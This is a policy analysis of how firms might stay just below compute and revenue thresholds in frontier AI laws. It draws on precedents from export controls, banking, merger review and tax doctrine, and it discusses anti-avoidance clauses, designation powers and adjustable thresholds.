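The closest precedent involves AI chips. In October 2022 a new US Commerce Department control required a licence to export certain chips to China only if they reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

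Nvidia's A100 chip reached both the processing and link-speed thresholds. By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a slower link to other chips. In 2023, it sold a similarly modified version of its newer H100, called the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
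| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Above | Above |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Below |

This was lawful, and Nvidia did it openly. The slower link made the chips less useful for training large models, but DeepSeek still trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, using software that worked around the slower link.

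In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that suppliers couldn't avoid the controls by selling several smaller chips instead of one large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the new controls. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed is valuable for running models, and those limits didn't cover it. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, though it began granting licences that summer.

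Nvidia offered the first redesigned chip within weeks, while the government took a year to change the rule. Each time, Nvidia reduced what the rule measured and kept as much as it could of what customers wanted. A developer can do the same with training compute by relying more on distillation or on compute used after training. The main difference is that chip specifications are public, so the Commerce Department could see exactly what Nvidia had done.

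### What AI developers have done so far

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI developer limiting a training run, splitting a company or moving revenue to stay outside a frontier AI law. Most available evidence is about companies that are openly covered or that volunteered for similar duties.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is the clearest public statement about models below a threshold. The company was probably not trying to avoid coverage, since it has also recommended lowering the threshold.

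Some developers have published safety frameworks that no law required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Cohere, Naver and G42 were among them and later did so, although none of the three is known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. A company can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty, but these three evidently weren't determined to avoid publishing a framework.

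Companies have also resisted regulation openly. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies remained subject to the AI Act, because the code is only one way to show compliance.

A complaint can be about whether a developer complied with a law rather than whether the law covers it. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. It disputed what the framework required, but did not argue that the law didn't apply to it.

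Official lists can't yet show how organisations behave near the thresholds. New York's first filing deadline is January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but that list can't identify providers that deliberately kept a model just below 10^25 operations.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Suppose 100 models had training totals spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The number expected between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 would be

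100 × log₁₀(10 ÷ 9) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.3

A true count of five would be more than twice the expected number, but chance alone would produce five or more about 8% of the time. Outsiders also couldn't count them reliably, because typical errors in public compute estimates are far larger than the 10% range in question. The Cleveland Fed could not analyse six banks whose assets were public, and AI developers publish much less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry.

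Researchers also can't compare the number of models on either side of the 10^26 threshold before and after it entered US policy in October 2023, because no model is known to have reached it by then. Fitting a smooth curve is difficult too, since the compute used for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. A training plan that changed after legal advice, or an employee's account of one, would be much better evidence than any statistical test.

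### Which patterns are likely to carry over

Training compute is more like the headcount that French firms declared than their payroll records, because developers calculate the total themselves and the state laws don't specifically require them to send it to anyone. Revenue is more like the payroll records, because auditors and tax authorities also check it. If developers misstate either figure, it is more likely to be compute. But misreporting is probably riskier for them than for a French firm with 52 employees, because far more people could reveal it.

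The bank study suggests that avoidance can be rational even when compliance costs are low. If its formula held for AI developers, a developer could justify cutting training compute by up to about 14% to avoid a compliance cost equal to 1% of the profit it expects from a model. The formula may not hold when developers are competing closely for customers, and is more plausible for a company that sells AI as one feature of a larger product.

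Size-based rules also affect newcomers and established companies differently. A newly listed US company that loses its exemptions at the $700 million threshold can't regain them, and the marginal company in this group was willing to reduce its public float by about a sixth to stay below the threshold. The state AI laws seem to work similarly. Having trained one frontier model is apparently enough to keep a developer covered, so a company that hasn't yet trained one has the most to gain from waiting. The incentive to wait should be weaker for start-ups, which would take on only the lighter duties, just as banks bunched less below thresholds that triggered fewer duties.

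Ewens and colleagues found that most companies stayed below a float threshold for only a few years, because they wanted to grow. AI developers also want to grow, and their compute budgets have been rising much faster than most companies' share values. But a French firm that stays at 49 employees limits its output, while a developer that stays at 9 × 10^25 operations can still release a better model every year as its algorithms improve. The developer could therefore stay below the threshold for much longer without falling behind.

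## Clauses that disregard avoidance

Lawmakers in other fields have used four main drafting techniques to stop companies from staying below thresholds to avoid the law. An aggregation rule applies the threshold to the total of several amounts. A ban on splitting makes it unlawful to divide something to stay below a threshold. A substance rule requires officials to ignore an arrangement made to escape the law and to apply the law to what really happened. A corporate-form rule lets a court treat separate companies as one.

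Officials can apply an aggregation rule by arithmetic alone, without proving anyone's purpose. The other techniques usually require that proof, which makes them harder to enforce, but they can cover schemes that the drafters didn't foresee.

### Adding amounts together and banning splits

American cash-reporting rules combine an aggregation rule with a ban on splitting transactions. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury. Under 31 CFR 1010.313, the bank must treat several cash deposits on one business day as a single deposit if it knows they are by or for the same person. If a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, the bank must report a $12,000 deposit, even if the customer had an innocent reason for making two trips.

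This doesn't work when nobody can see all the amounts. If the customer pays $9,000 into each of two banks, neither bank has anything to report. Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", even if they earned the money honestly. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

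The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places extra duties on very large online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One of its numerical tests is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under article 13, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent the thresholds. If a company split a marketplace with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each to escape the Act, the European Commission could still designate the company as a gatekeeper.

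Article 13 also lets the Commission demand information from a company it suspects of splitting its services. A similar power would be useful for AI, because developers that stay below a state threshold file nothing, and officials would otherwise have little information about them.

A ban on splitting has to specify what companies may not split. Article 13 bans splitting services, so it wouldn't stop a platform from getting below 45 million users by closing in a few countries. A similar ban for AI could cover splitting training runs.

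### Looking at the substance of a deal

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), usually known as Rule 801.90, is a substance rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under it, officials must disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

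In 2016, Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment business to Canon before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. They arranged for a new holding company to buy all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to acquire the rest. Formally, neither purchase required a merger filing.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain that the holding company had no reason to care how the business performed, because it would hand the business to Canon for a fixed fee. The agencies therefore treated the deal as an immediate sale to Canon. Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, about 0.04% of the price, to settle the case.

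To judge a structure's purpose, FTC staff ask whether the benefit that motivated it came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish to get the money quickly was legitimate, but the structure did this only by delaying the filing, so it was an avoidance device. A structure that companies chose to save tax would not be an avoidance device, even if it also removed the need to file.

Intending to avoid the filing is a violation only if the underlying deal required notification. An investor who deliberately buys shares worth slightly less than the threshold does not commit a violation, because the investor really did buy fewer shares.

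But the investor can't have someone else buy the rest. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes several such cases from the late 1980s, when the threshold was $15 million. In one group, each investor bought some shares and had an investment bank buy more, under an agreement that let either side transfer the bank's shares to the investor later. The government argued that the bank was only the investor's agent. Donald Trump, one of the investors, agreed to pay $750,000.

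In another case, the British company Beazer bought $14.8 million of an American company's shares and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. No partner owned half of the partnership, so under the merger rules nobody controlled it and it didn't have to file. Beazer later bought out its partners on terms they had negotiated in advance. It agreed to pay $760,000 to settle the case.

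California's privacy law has a narrower substance rule. Section 1798.190 of the California Civil Code, *Anti-Avoidance* (2020), requires a court or the state's privacy agency to disregard intermediate steps that were parts of a single transaction "intended from the beginning" to avoid the law.

Suppose a retailer wants to sell customer data to an advertiser without giving customers the right to opt out. It gives the data to a contractor for free, the contractor passes it to the advertiser, and the advertiser pays the retailer for "consulting". If the retailer planned these steps from the start, a court can ignore the contractor and treat the arrangement as a sale.

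The original 2018 version of the clause in the California Civil Code mentioned only courts. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which extended the clause to the agency and added a second test. Under that test, now in the Code, officials can disregard steps that companies took to avoid the definition of a sale by removing the payment, if one of the companies still gets something of value. A rule limited to sequences of steps would not have covered a simple swap of data for free advertising, because a swap has no intermediate steps to disregard.

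### SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities

The enrolled text of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable in some cases. A court would have had to find both that the companies designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or a court order.

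This clause affected only who paid for a violation, not who had to comply with the law. Suppose a parent company spent $140 million on compute to train a covered model through a subsidiary with no assets, and the subsidiary broke the law in a way that caused a death. The penalty for a first violation of that kind could reach 10% of the compute cost, or $14 million, and the court could make the parent pay it.

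But if the parent had divided the training between two subsidiaries so that neither was a developer under the bill, nobody would have broken the law, so there would have been no liability to share. The clause would not have helped, but the bill's definition of a person might have, because it included groups acting in concert.

This is an inference from the wording, since the bill never became law and no court interpreted it. The clause was in the bill's enforcement section, and its stated purpose was to carry out "the intent of this section". The California Legislature's June 2024 committee analysis also summarised an earlier version as a rule about liability.

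### Anti-avoidance provisions in the AI laws

The table compares the state and EU laws, the federal bill and SB 1047. No court or regulator has confirmed the interpretations of the texts in its entries.

| Law | What it adds together | Ban on splitting | Substance rule | Corporate-form rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Affiliates' revenue; stages of a model's training | None | None | None |
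| New York RAISE Act | Same; also treats a group acting in concert as one person | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train a model | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Affiliates' revenue and AI spending; stages of a model's training | None in its definitions or threshold rules | None in its definitions or threshold rules | None in its definitions or threshold rules |
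| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Treats a group acting in concert as one person | None | None | Yes, for liability only |

The laws rely almost entirely on aggregation, but none adds affiliates' compute together. Their bans on false statements deal with evasion, so they do not apply to a company that is honest about how it arranged its training.

The Illinois General Assembly gave its agency no general power to write rules under the Act, but New York may be able to adopt a substance rule without new legislation. The New York State Assembly's amendment lets the state's AI office make regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The FTC set a precedent when it wrote Rule 801.90 under its general power to make rules for the merger law. A New York regulation that treated a sham division of a training run as one run would have a fair chance of surviving in court, because it would apply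 the legislature's own threshold to the real facts. A regulation that covered a genuine run of 9 × 10^25 operations would probably fail, because it would change the threshold.

The U.S. House bill gives the Under Secretary for AI Security detailed instructions on what to regulate, including the criteria for a substantial modification. Its rulemaking section does not list avoidance as a subject, so the argument for a similar federal rule would be weaker.

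### An illustrative clause and four cases

A short substance rule for the state laws might read:

> (a) If a person takes a step to keep a developer or model below a threshold in this Act, a court or the agency shall disregard that step and apply the Act to the substance of the arrangement.
>
> (b) If several persons carry out the arrangement together, the Act applies to them as one developer.
>
> (c) Training a model with less computing power is not in itself a step under paragraph (a).

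Paragraph (a) adapts the merger rule, and paragraph (b) makes clear who has to comply. No legislature has considered this clause, so the results below are predictions about how a court would apply it.

**Stopping below the threshold.** Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 on legal advice. Paragraph (c) protects the developer. The result would probably be the same without that paragraph, because a court that disregarded the decision to stop would still find that only 9.9 × 10^25 operations were used to train the model. The developer is in the same position as the investor who bought fewer shares.

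**Distillation.** Suppose a laboratory trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it to train a student model with 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and sells only the student. It probably did this because the student is cheaper to run, in which case paragraph (a) doesn't apply.

Even if emails proved that the laboratory only wanted to avoid publishing a transparency report, the clause would be hard to apply. If a court disregarded the distillation, there would be no student model to regulate, and if it kept the student, the clause would not require it to add the teacher's compute. A legislature that wants to cover student models needs a specific counting rule, such as the distillation clause that New York removed.

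Company A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and company B continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. If both belong to a parent that divided the work to stay below the threshold, a court would ignore the division. Under paragraph (b), the companies would be one developer with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, and nobody would have to decide which company's computing power counted.

The clause would also cover independent companies that agreed on the division in advance for the same purpose. The merger cases suggest that a promise by B to buy A's model at a fixed price, however well it turned out, would be useful evidence. A would then look like B's agent, much like the investment banks in the 1980s.

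But if A trained the model for itself and sold it to B a year later, the clause wouldn't apply, because neither company was trying to avoid the law. On the narrow reading of California's definition, the finished frontier model would still have no developer under the law. A better fix would be to count the compute already used to train a model towards the total of any company that continues its training. The rule should apply only above a minimum amount of further training, so that small fine-tuning jobs don't make a company a frontier developer.

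A group with $3 billion in revenue might spin out its laboratory, leaving the laboratory with $20 million. The FTC has published a letter that an enquirer sent to its staff about transferring shares to a trust. The letter cites an informal interpretation of the merger rules, under which a change of ownership could be an avoidance device if it was a sham or if the parties reversed it soon after the deal. The enquirer understood that the reasons for the change otherwise didn't matter.

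On that approach, the separation is real if the group gives the laboratory's shares to its own thousands of shareholders and the laboratory then chooses its own managers. The laboratory would not be a large frontier developer, even if a legal memo had recommended the spin-out. If the group instead sells the shares to a friendly holding company for a token sum and keeps an option to buy them back in 2029, a court could disregard the sale and count the group's $3 billion.

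### Deals that resemble an acquisition

The hardest cases are deals that have a real effect but leave formal ownership unchanged. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its founder and other executives. The deal was worth $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) and $20 billion according to HSF Kramer. Neither taking a non-exclusive licence nor hiring staff requires a merger filing, so Nvidia and Groq didn't make one.

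The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains why that may be hard to prove. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, so officials would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though control didn't formally change. Two senators argue that Groq will fall behind without its key engineers, which would make its technology less valuable to others.

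HSF Kramer thinks Rule 801.90 should not apply to deals like this without some sign of subterfuge. It accepts that the answer could change if the start-up dissolved after granting the licence, because the licence would then be exclusive in practice.

A similar deal could affect coverage under the AI laws. Suppose a software group with $40 billion in revenue licenses a start-up's frontier model and hires its researchers instead of buying the company. The group hasn't trained any models, so it isn't a frontier developer, and the start-up has only the lighter duties if its revenue is below $500 million. The parties would have to consider the size of the licence fee, since a fee of $600 million would probably count as revenue and make the start-up a large frontier developer the following year.

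The illustrative clause would apply only if a court decided that the group had in substance acquired the start-up. A court could easily decide this if the start-up had become an empty shell, but would find it much harder if the start-up still had customers and was training a new model.

### Certainty, notice and proof

A clause based on purpose and substance lacks some of the certainty that makes numerical thresholds attractive. HSF Kramer calls the line between legitimate structuring and avoidance under the merger rule "necessarily imprecise". Companies also can't always get an official answer. Verne (2011), replying for the FTC's merger-notification staff, wrote that the staff no longer advised on whether a structure was an avoidance device, because they couldn't know the parties' intent.

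Official advice can also change. Under FTC guidance from 2003, special dividends, which a company can use to pay out cash before a sale, could never count as avoidance devices. FTC staff later withdrew that assurance.

Paragraph (c) of the illustrative clause limits this problem. A developer that trains its own model on chips it owns or rents could still rely on the number of operations. Most of the uncertainty would fall on companies that divide a training run, restructure or buy a partly trained model, and they usually have lawyers involved already.

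Some companies would still have reason to worry about innocent deals. In HSF Kramer's example, two investors each take 49% of a new company and an unrelated party takes 2%. They choose this structure so that nobody controls the company and the purchase it makes needs no filing. HSF Kramer argues that this is lawful if the owners intend to keep the arrangement, but not if they have agreed to transfer the 2% to the investors later. FTC staff (2005) also saw no avoidance issue in a purchase that two groups of investors planned to make through a new company. An AI joint venture split 49/49/2 could stay below the revenue threshold because neither investor's revenue would count.

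Under the US constitution, a law that imposes penalties must give people fair notice of what it prohibits. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts should apply this rule less strictly to business regulation with civil penalties, and that a requirement to prove knowledge or intent can make a vague law fairer. A clause that applies only when a developer was trying to escape the law is unlikely to take that developer by surprise.

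Proving that someone meant to avoid a threshold may not be enough to convict them, as the cash-structuring law shows. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks to pay a casino debt. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government hadn't proved he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

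An AI law could solve much of the problem by starting the duties only after the agency disregarded an arrangement and notified the developer. The developer would then have, for example, 90 days to publish a safety framework, and would face no penalty for the period before the notice. However, avoidance would have no consequences for the developer until someone discovered it.

Proving purpose may be the biggest obstacle. A developer often has several reasons for what it does, and the clearest evidence of avoidance may be a legal memo that officials never see, because lawyers' advice to their clients is normally confidential, even in court. Officials would otherwise have to rely on when the developer changed its plans, on employees' evidence, or on terms that make no commercial sense, such as a price of $900 for all the voting shares in a $6 billion business. The penalty cases that HSF Kramer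 describes all ended in settlements, so they give little guidance on how much evidence a court would require.

A legislature could shift the burden of proof to related companies. If two affiliates trained the same model, the law could presume that they divided the work to avoid the threshold unless they proved otherwise.

### The risk to efficient training

Without paragraph (c), a substance rule could discourage developers from saving compute. Suppose researchers cut a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 7 × 10^25 by filtering data better, and a manager writes to colleagues that this will also save the company an audit. The researchers would have made the change anyway, but an official could use the message as evidence of avoidance. Developers probably wouldn't waste $70 million of chip time to prevent this, but they might become more careful about what they write down, which would make real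 avoidance harder to prove.

With paragraph (c), the clause doesn't cover the easiest way to avoid the law, which is to use slightly less compute. It also does little about distillation. It mainly helps against divided training runs and sham changes of ownership, and no AI developer is known to have tried either.

A rule that added together the compute that affiliates use on the same model would deal with sister companies more simply. Officials wouldn't have to prove that the companies meant to avoid the law, and few innocent companies would be affected, since affiliates that train the same model are almost always working together. That rule seems worth adopting first, and a substance rule could then cover independent companies that cooperate and schemes that nobody has thought of yet.

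### What courts could do without a clause

Judges have sometimes disregarded avoidance without express instruction from the legislature, especially in tax cases. Under several doctrines listed in *The Sham Transaction Doctrine* (Moore, 1989), courts have ignored transactions they considered fictitious, required a business purpose, preferred substance to form, and treated a series of steps as one transaction. Moore considered the sham transaction doctrine outmoded and unnecessary.

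The best-known example is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. To pay less tax on them, she created a second company, moved the shares into it, closed it within days and took the shares herself. These steps followed the wording of a tax rule on company reorganisations. The Supreme Court held that they weren't a reorganisation within the meaning of the law, because the second company had no business purpose.

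HSF Kramer cites Judge Learned Hand's principle that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and argues that companies should have the same freedom under the merger rules. Hand stated that principle in the 1934 appeal decision in Gregory's case, but still ruled against her.

Employment law has a closer precedent for AI thresholds. *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999) concerned federal discrimination laws that exempt very small employers. Judge Richard Posner wrote that courts should normally count only the employees of the company concerned, but should count the whole group's employees if the group had split itself into small companies for the express purpose of avoiding those laws. A court could apply the same reasoning to a parent company that divided a training run between two subsidiaries.

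A developer would have strong arguments against this. The AI laws impose penalties, and courts often resolve real doubt about a penalty in the defendant's favour. The compute threshold is a precise number, whereas "reorganisation" left the Supreme Court room to consider what Congress meant. In California, the developer could add that the legislature had already used an anti-avoidance clause in its privacy law and a corporate-form rule in SB 1047, so it knew how to write such provisions for SB 53. Courts would probably intervene only in blatant cases, such as a subsidiary that had no staff of its own and existed only to hold half of a training run.

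The EU's Court of Justice applies a broader principle against the abuse of rights. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported potato products to Switzerland, claimed EU export payments and immediately brought the goods back. The court held that authorities could reclaim the money if the company had met the formal conditions artificially to gain an advantage that defeated the purpose of the rules. It's less clear whether the principle would apply to a provider that keeps its model below 10^25 operations, because the provider is escaping a duty rather than claiming a payment. The Commission has less need of the principle, since the AI Act lets it designate a model below the threshold.

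## Designation powers, adjustable thresholds and tests based on the company

With a fixed threshold, developers know exactly how much compute they can use before the duties begin. Lawmakers can make avoidance less reliable by letting officials designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Lawmakers can also base coverage on how much a company spends on AI instead of on its models.

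### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, quoted in the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*, gives two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk tier. Tests such as benchmarks can show that the model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can decide to classify it. Neither depends on a number of operations. The threshold of 10^25 operations is in a separate paragraph and only creates a presumption.

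The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It then uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, to decide whether the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those described in article 51. The criteria begin with the model's parameters, training data and compute. Bommasani and colleagues mention several others, including training cost, energy use, benchmark results and reach, which counts as high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

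The word "impact" could matter for distilled models. Suppose a laboratory uses 5.6 × 10^24 operations to make a student model and sells it to 12,000 European businesses. The student scores slightly below the best models on most tests, so it doesn't clearly match their capabilities, but the Commission could still designate it because of its reach.

The laboratory could reply by citing the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which describes designation as a power over models that already meet the requirements, when the Commission didn't know about them or the provider failed to notify it. On that reading, the Commission could use designation to catch models that were missed, but not to extend the tier to every popular model. The annex's wording favours the Commission, but no court has considered the point.

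If a provider contests the presumption, *Article 52* requires the European Commission to reject arguments the provider hasn't sufficiently substantiated, and the model then stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Rebuttal should work best for models that are weak for the amount of compute used to train them. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and produces a model about as good as GPT-4. Such a model is far behind today's most advanced models, so the developer seems to have a strong case. If the Commission routinely accepted such arguments, developers of ordinary models would have less reason to stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations.

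As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reliable public report that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. Enforcement has barely started. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A unit that size can't closely examine every model below 10^25 FLOP, so it will probably depend on alerts from the panel and on noticing models that perform unusually well.

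Designation can cover a model that its developer kept just below the threshold, a model distilled from another, or a small model that gets much of its ability from reasoning for longer. It helps less when several companies divide the training. The Commission can designate the finished model, but it also needs a provider to hold responsible. If each company adds less than one third of the compute already used, the Commission would first have to depart from its own guideline on who becomes a provider.

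The drawback is that staying below 10^25 operations no longer guarantees that a provider will avoid systemic-risk duties. A provider could honestly calculate a total of 8 × 10^24 and still take on those duties after its model is on sale. Most small developers can be fairly confident that their models don't match the best in the world, so the uncertainty falls mainly on developers with very capable or very popular models, which seems reasonable.

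None of the three American state laws gives an agency this power, and a state that wanted it would first have to write a capability standard.

### Who can change the thresholds

Designation handles one model at a time. Changing the threshold affects every developer near it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take

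10^26 ÷ 2^(24/9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

two years later. The laws differ in who can respond to this. No court or regulator has confirmed the New York entry, which is an inference from the Act's wording.

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Can they lower it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Yes |
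| New York RAISE Act | Probably only the legislature | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Under Secretary for AI Security | No, only Congress could |

The Commission would use a delegated act, a rule that it makes under a power in the original law. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a web page for providers, described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review" without giving details.

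If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 operations, developers would gain more by avoiding the US state laws. A developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would then escape both the state laws and, unless the Commission designated the model, the EU's systemic-risk duties.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that amendments removed this power to address opponents' concerns and replaced it with the yearly recommendations. The first are due by January 1, 2027. If the legislature acted on them that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, on the nine-month estimate, developers would need about 4 × 10^25 operations to do what took 10^26 a year earlier.

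New York's AI office can make regulations to implement the RAISE Act, but replacing the Act's 10^26 threshold would probably exceed that power. The office could have a similar effect by clarifying what compute developers must count. For example, the Act leaves unclear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. A regulation that included it would put some more models above the threshold without changing the number, and a court would be more likely to accept that as implementing the Act.

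### The FRONTIER Act's one-way adjustment

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold and the amounts in the company tests. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the decision with reasons. An increase would go through the usual public comment procedure and take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

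The criteria for this power can require a lower threshold than the bill allows. The Under Secretary must choose thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities "present catastrophic risk", taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute. But if the Under Secretary found that models at 5 × 10^25 operations posed catastrophic risk, the bill would not allow a threshold below 10^26.

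The department would have wide discretion to raise the compute threshold. An increase to 10^27 would exempt every model with a published compute estimate, including Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. A court could overturn an increase that ignored the criteria, but it would probably give some weight to the department's technical judgement. Because the bill would also block new state laws of this kind, states might be unable to cover the exempted models.

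King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants the Under Secretary to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He also wants the bill to cover any foundation model that scores high enough on one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. That would cover many of the models that a compute threshold misses, but it would also give developers a reason to avoid the tests or train a model to do badly on them. The government would therefore need to run the tests itself or have an independent party run them.

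Lowering a threshold stops developers from relying on the old one, but they can then stay just below the new one. Banks did much the same when regulators raised the $50 billion threshold to $100 billion. A lower threshold could also cover past training. If a state changed its threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, a company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would arguably become a frontier developer because of that run. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to training that starts after a set date, but that rule would leave out models that developers had deliberately kept below the old threshold.

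### How many models would exceed each threshold

Whether a threshold should go up or down depends partly on how many models are above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that number for the end of 2028. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

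| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

To reach the medians, the number above 10^25 would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year and the number above 10^26 about 2.7-fold.

Later figures don't properly test Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 dates from about mid-2025, only a few months after the forecast, so it mostly confirms the starting point. For 10^26, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, and Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures would give just over 100 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts extrapolate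 from Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above that threshold may be too high. They fitted their forecast to years when developers improved models mainly by making training runs bigger. If other laboratories have similarly reduced the compute they use for training, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than forecast, and more of the capable ones will be below it.

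Maldonado uses the Epoch AI projection to argue that thresholds will cover too many models, and also objects that efficient training will let capable models fall below them. Both can be true, which makes it hard to choose a number. Raising the threshold would exempt a larger number of capable models, while lowering it to 10^25 would cover any new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 in 2023, even an ordinary one. Anthropic's proposal to use 10^25 only for large developers would exempt small companies. Maldonado instead wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That would make it harder for developers to predict, before training, whether the law would apply.

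Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, so regulators' workload would stay roughly constant.

With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, would exceed it. If another company then used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 would no longer be covered, even though the model hadn't changed. A developer would also need to know its competitors' compute to work out its own legal position. The threshold could never fall, since the record for the largest run can only rise. This kind of threshold therefore controls the number of covered models better than it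 deals with efficient ones.

### Covering the company instead of the model

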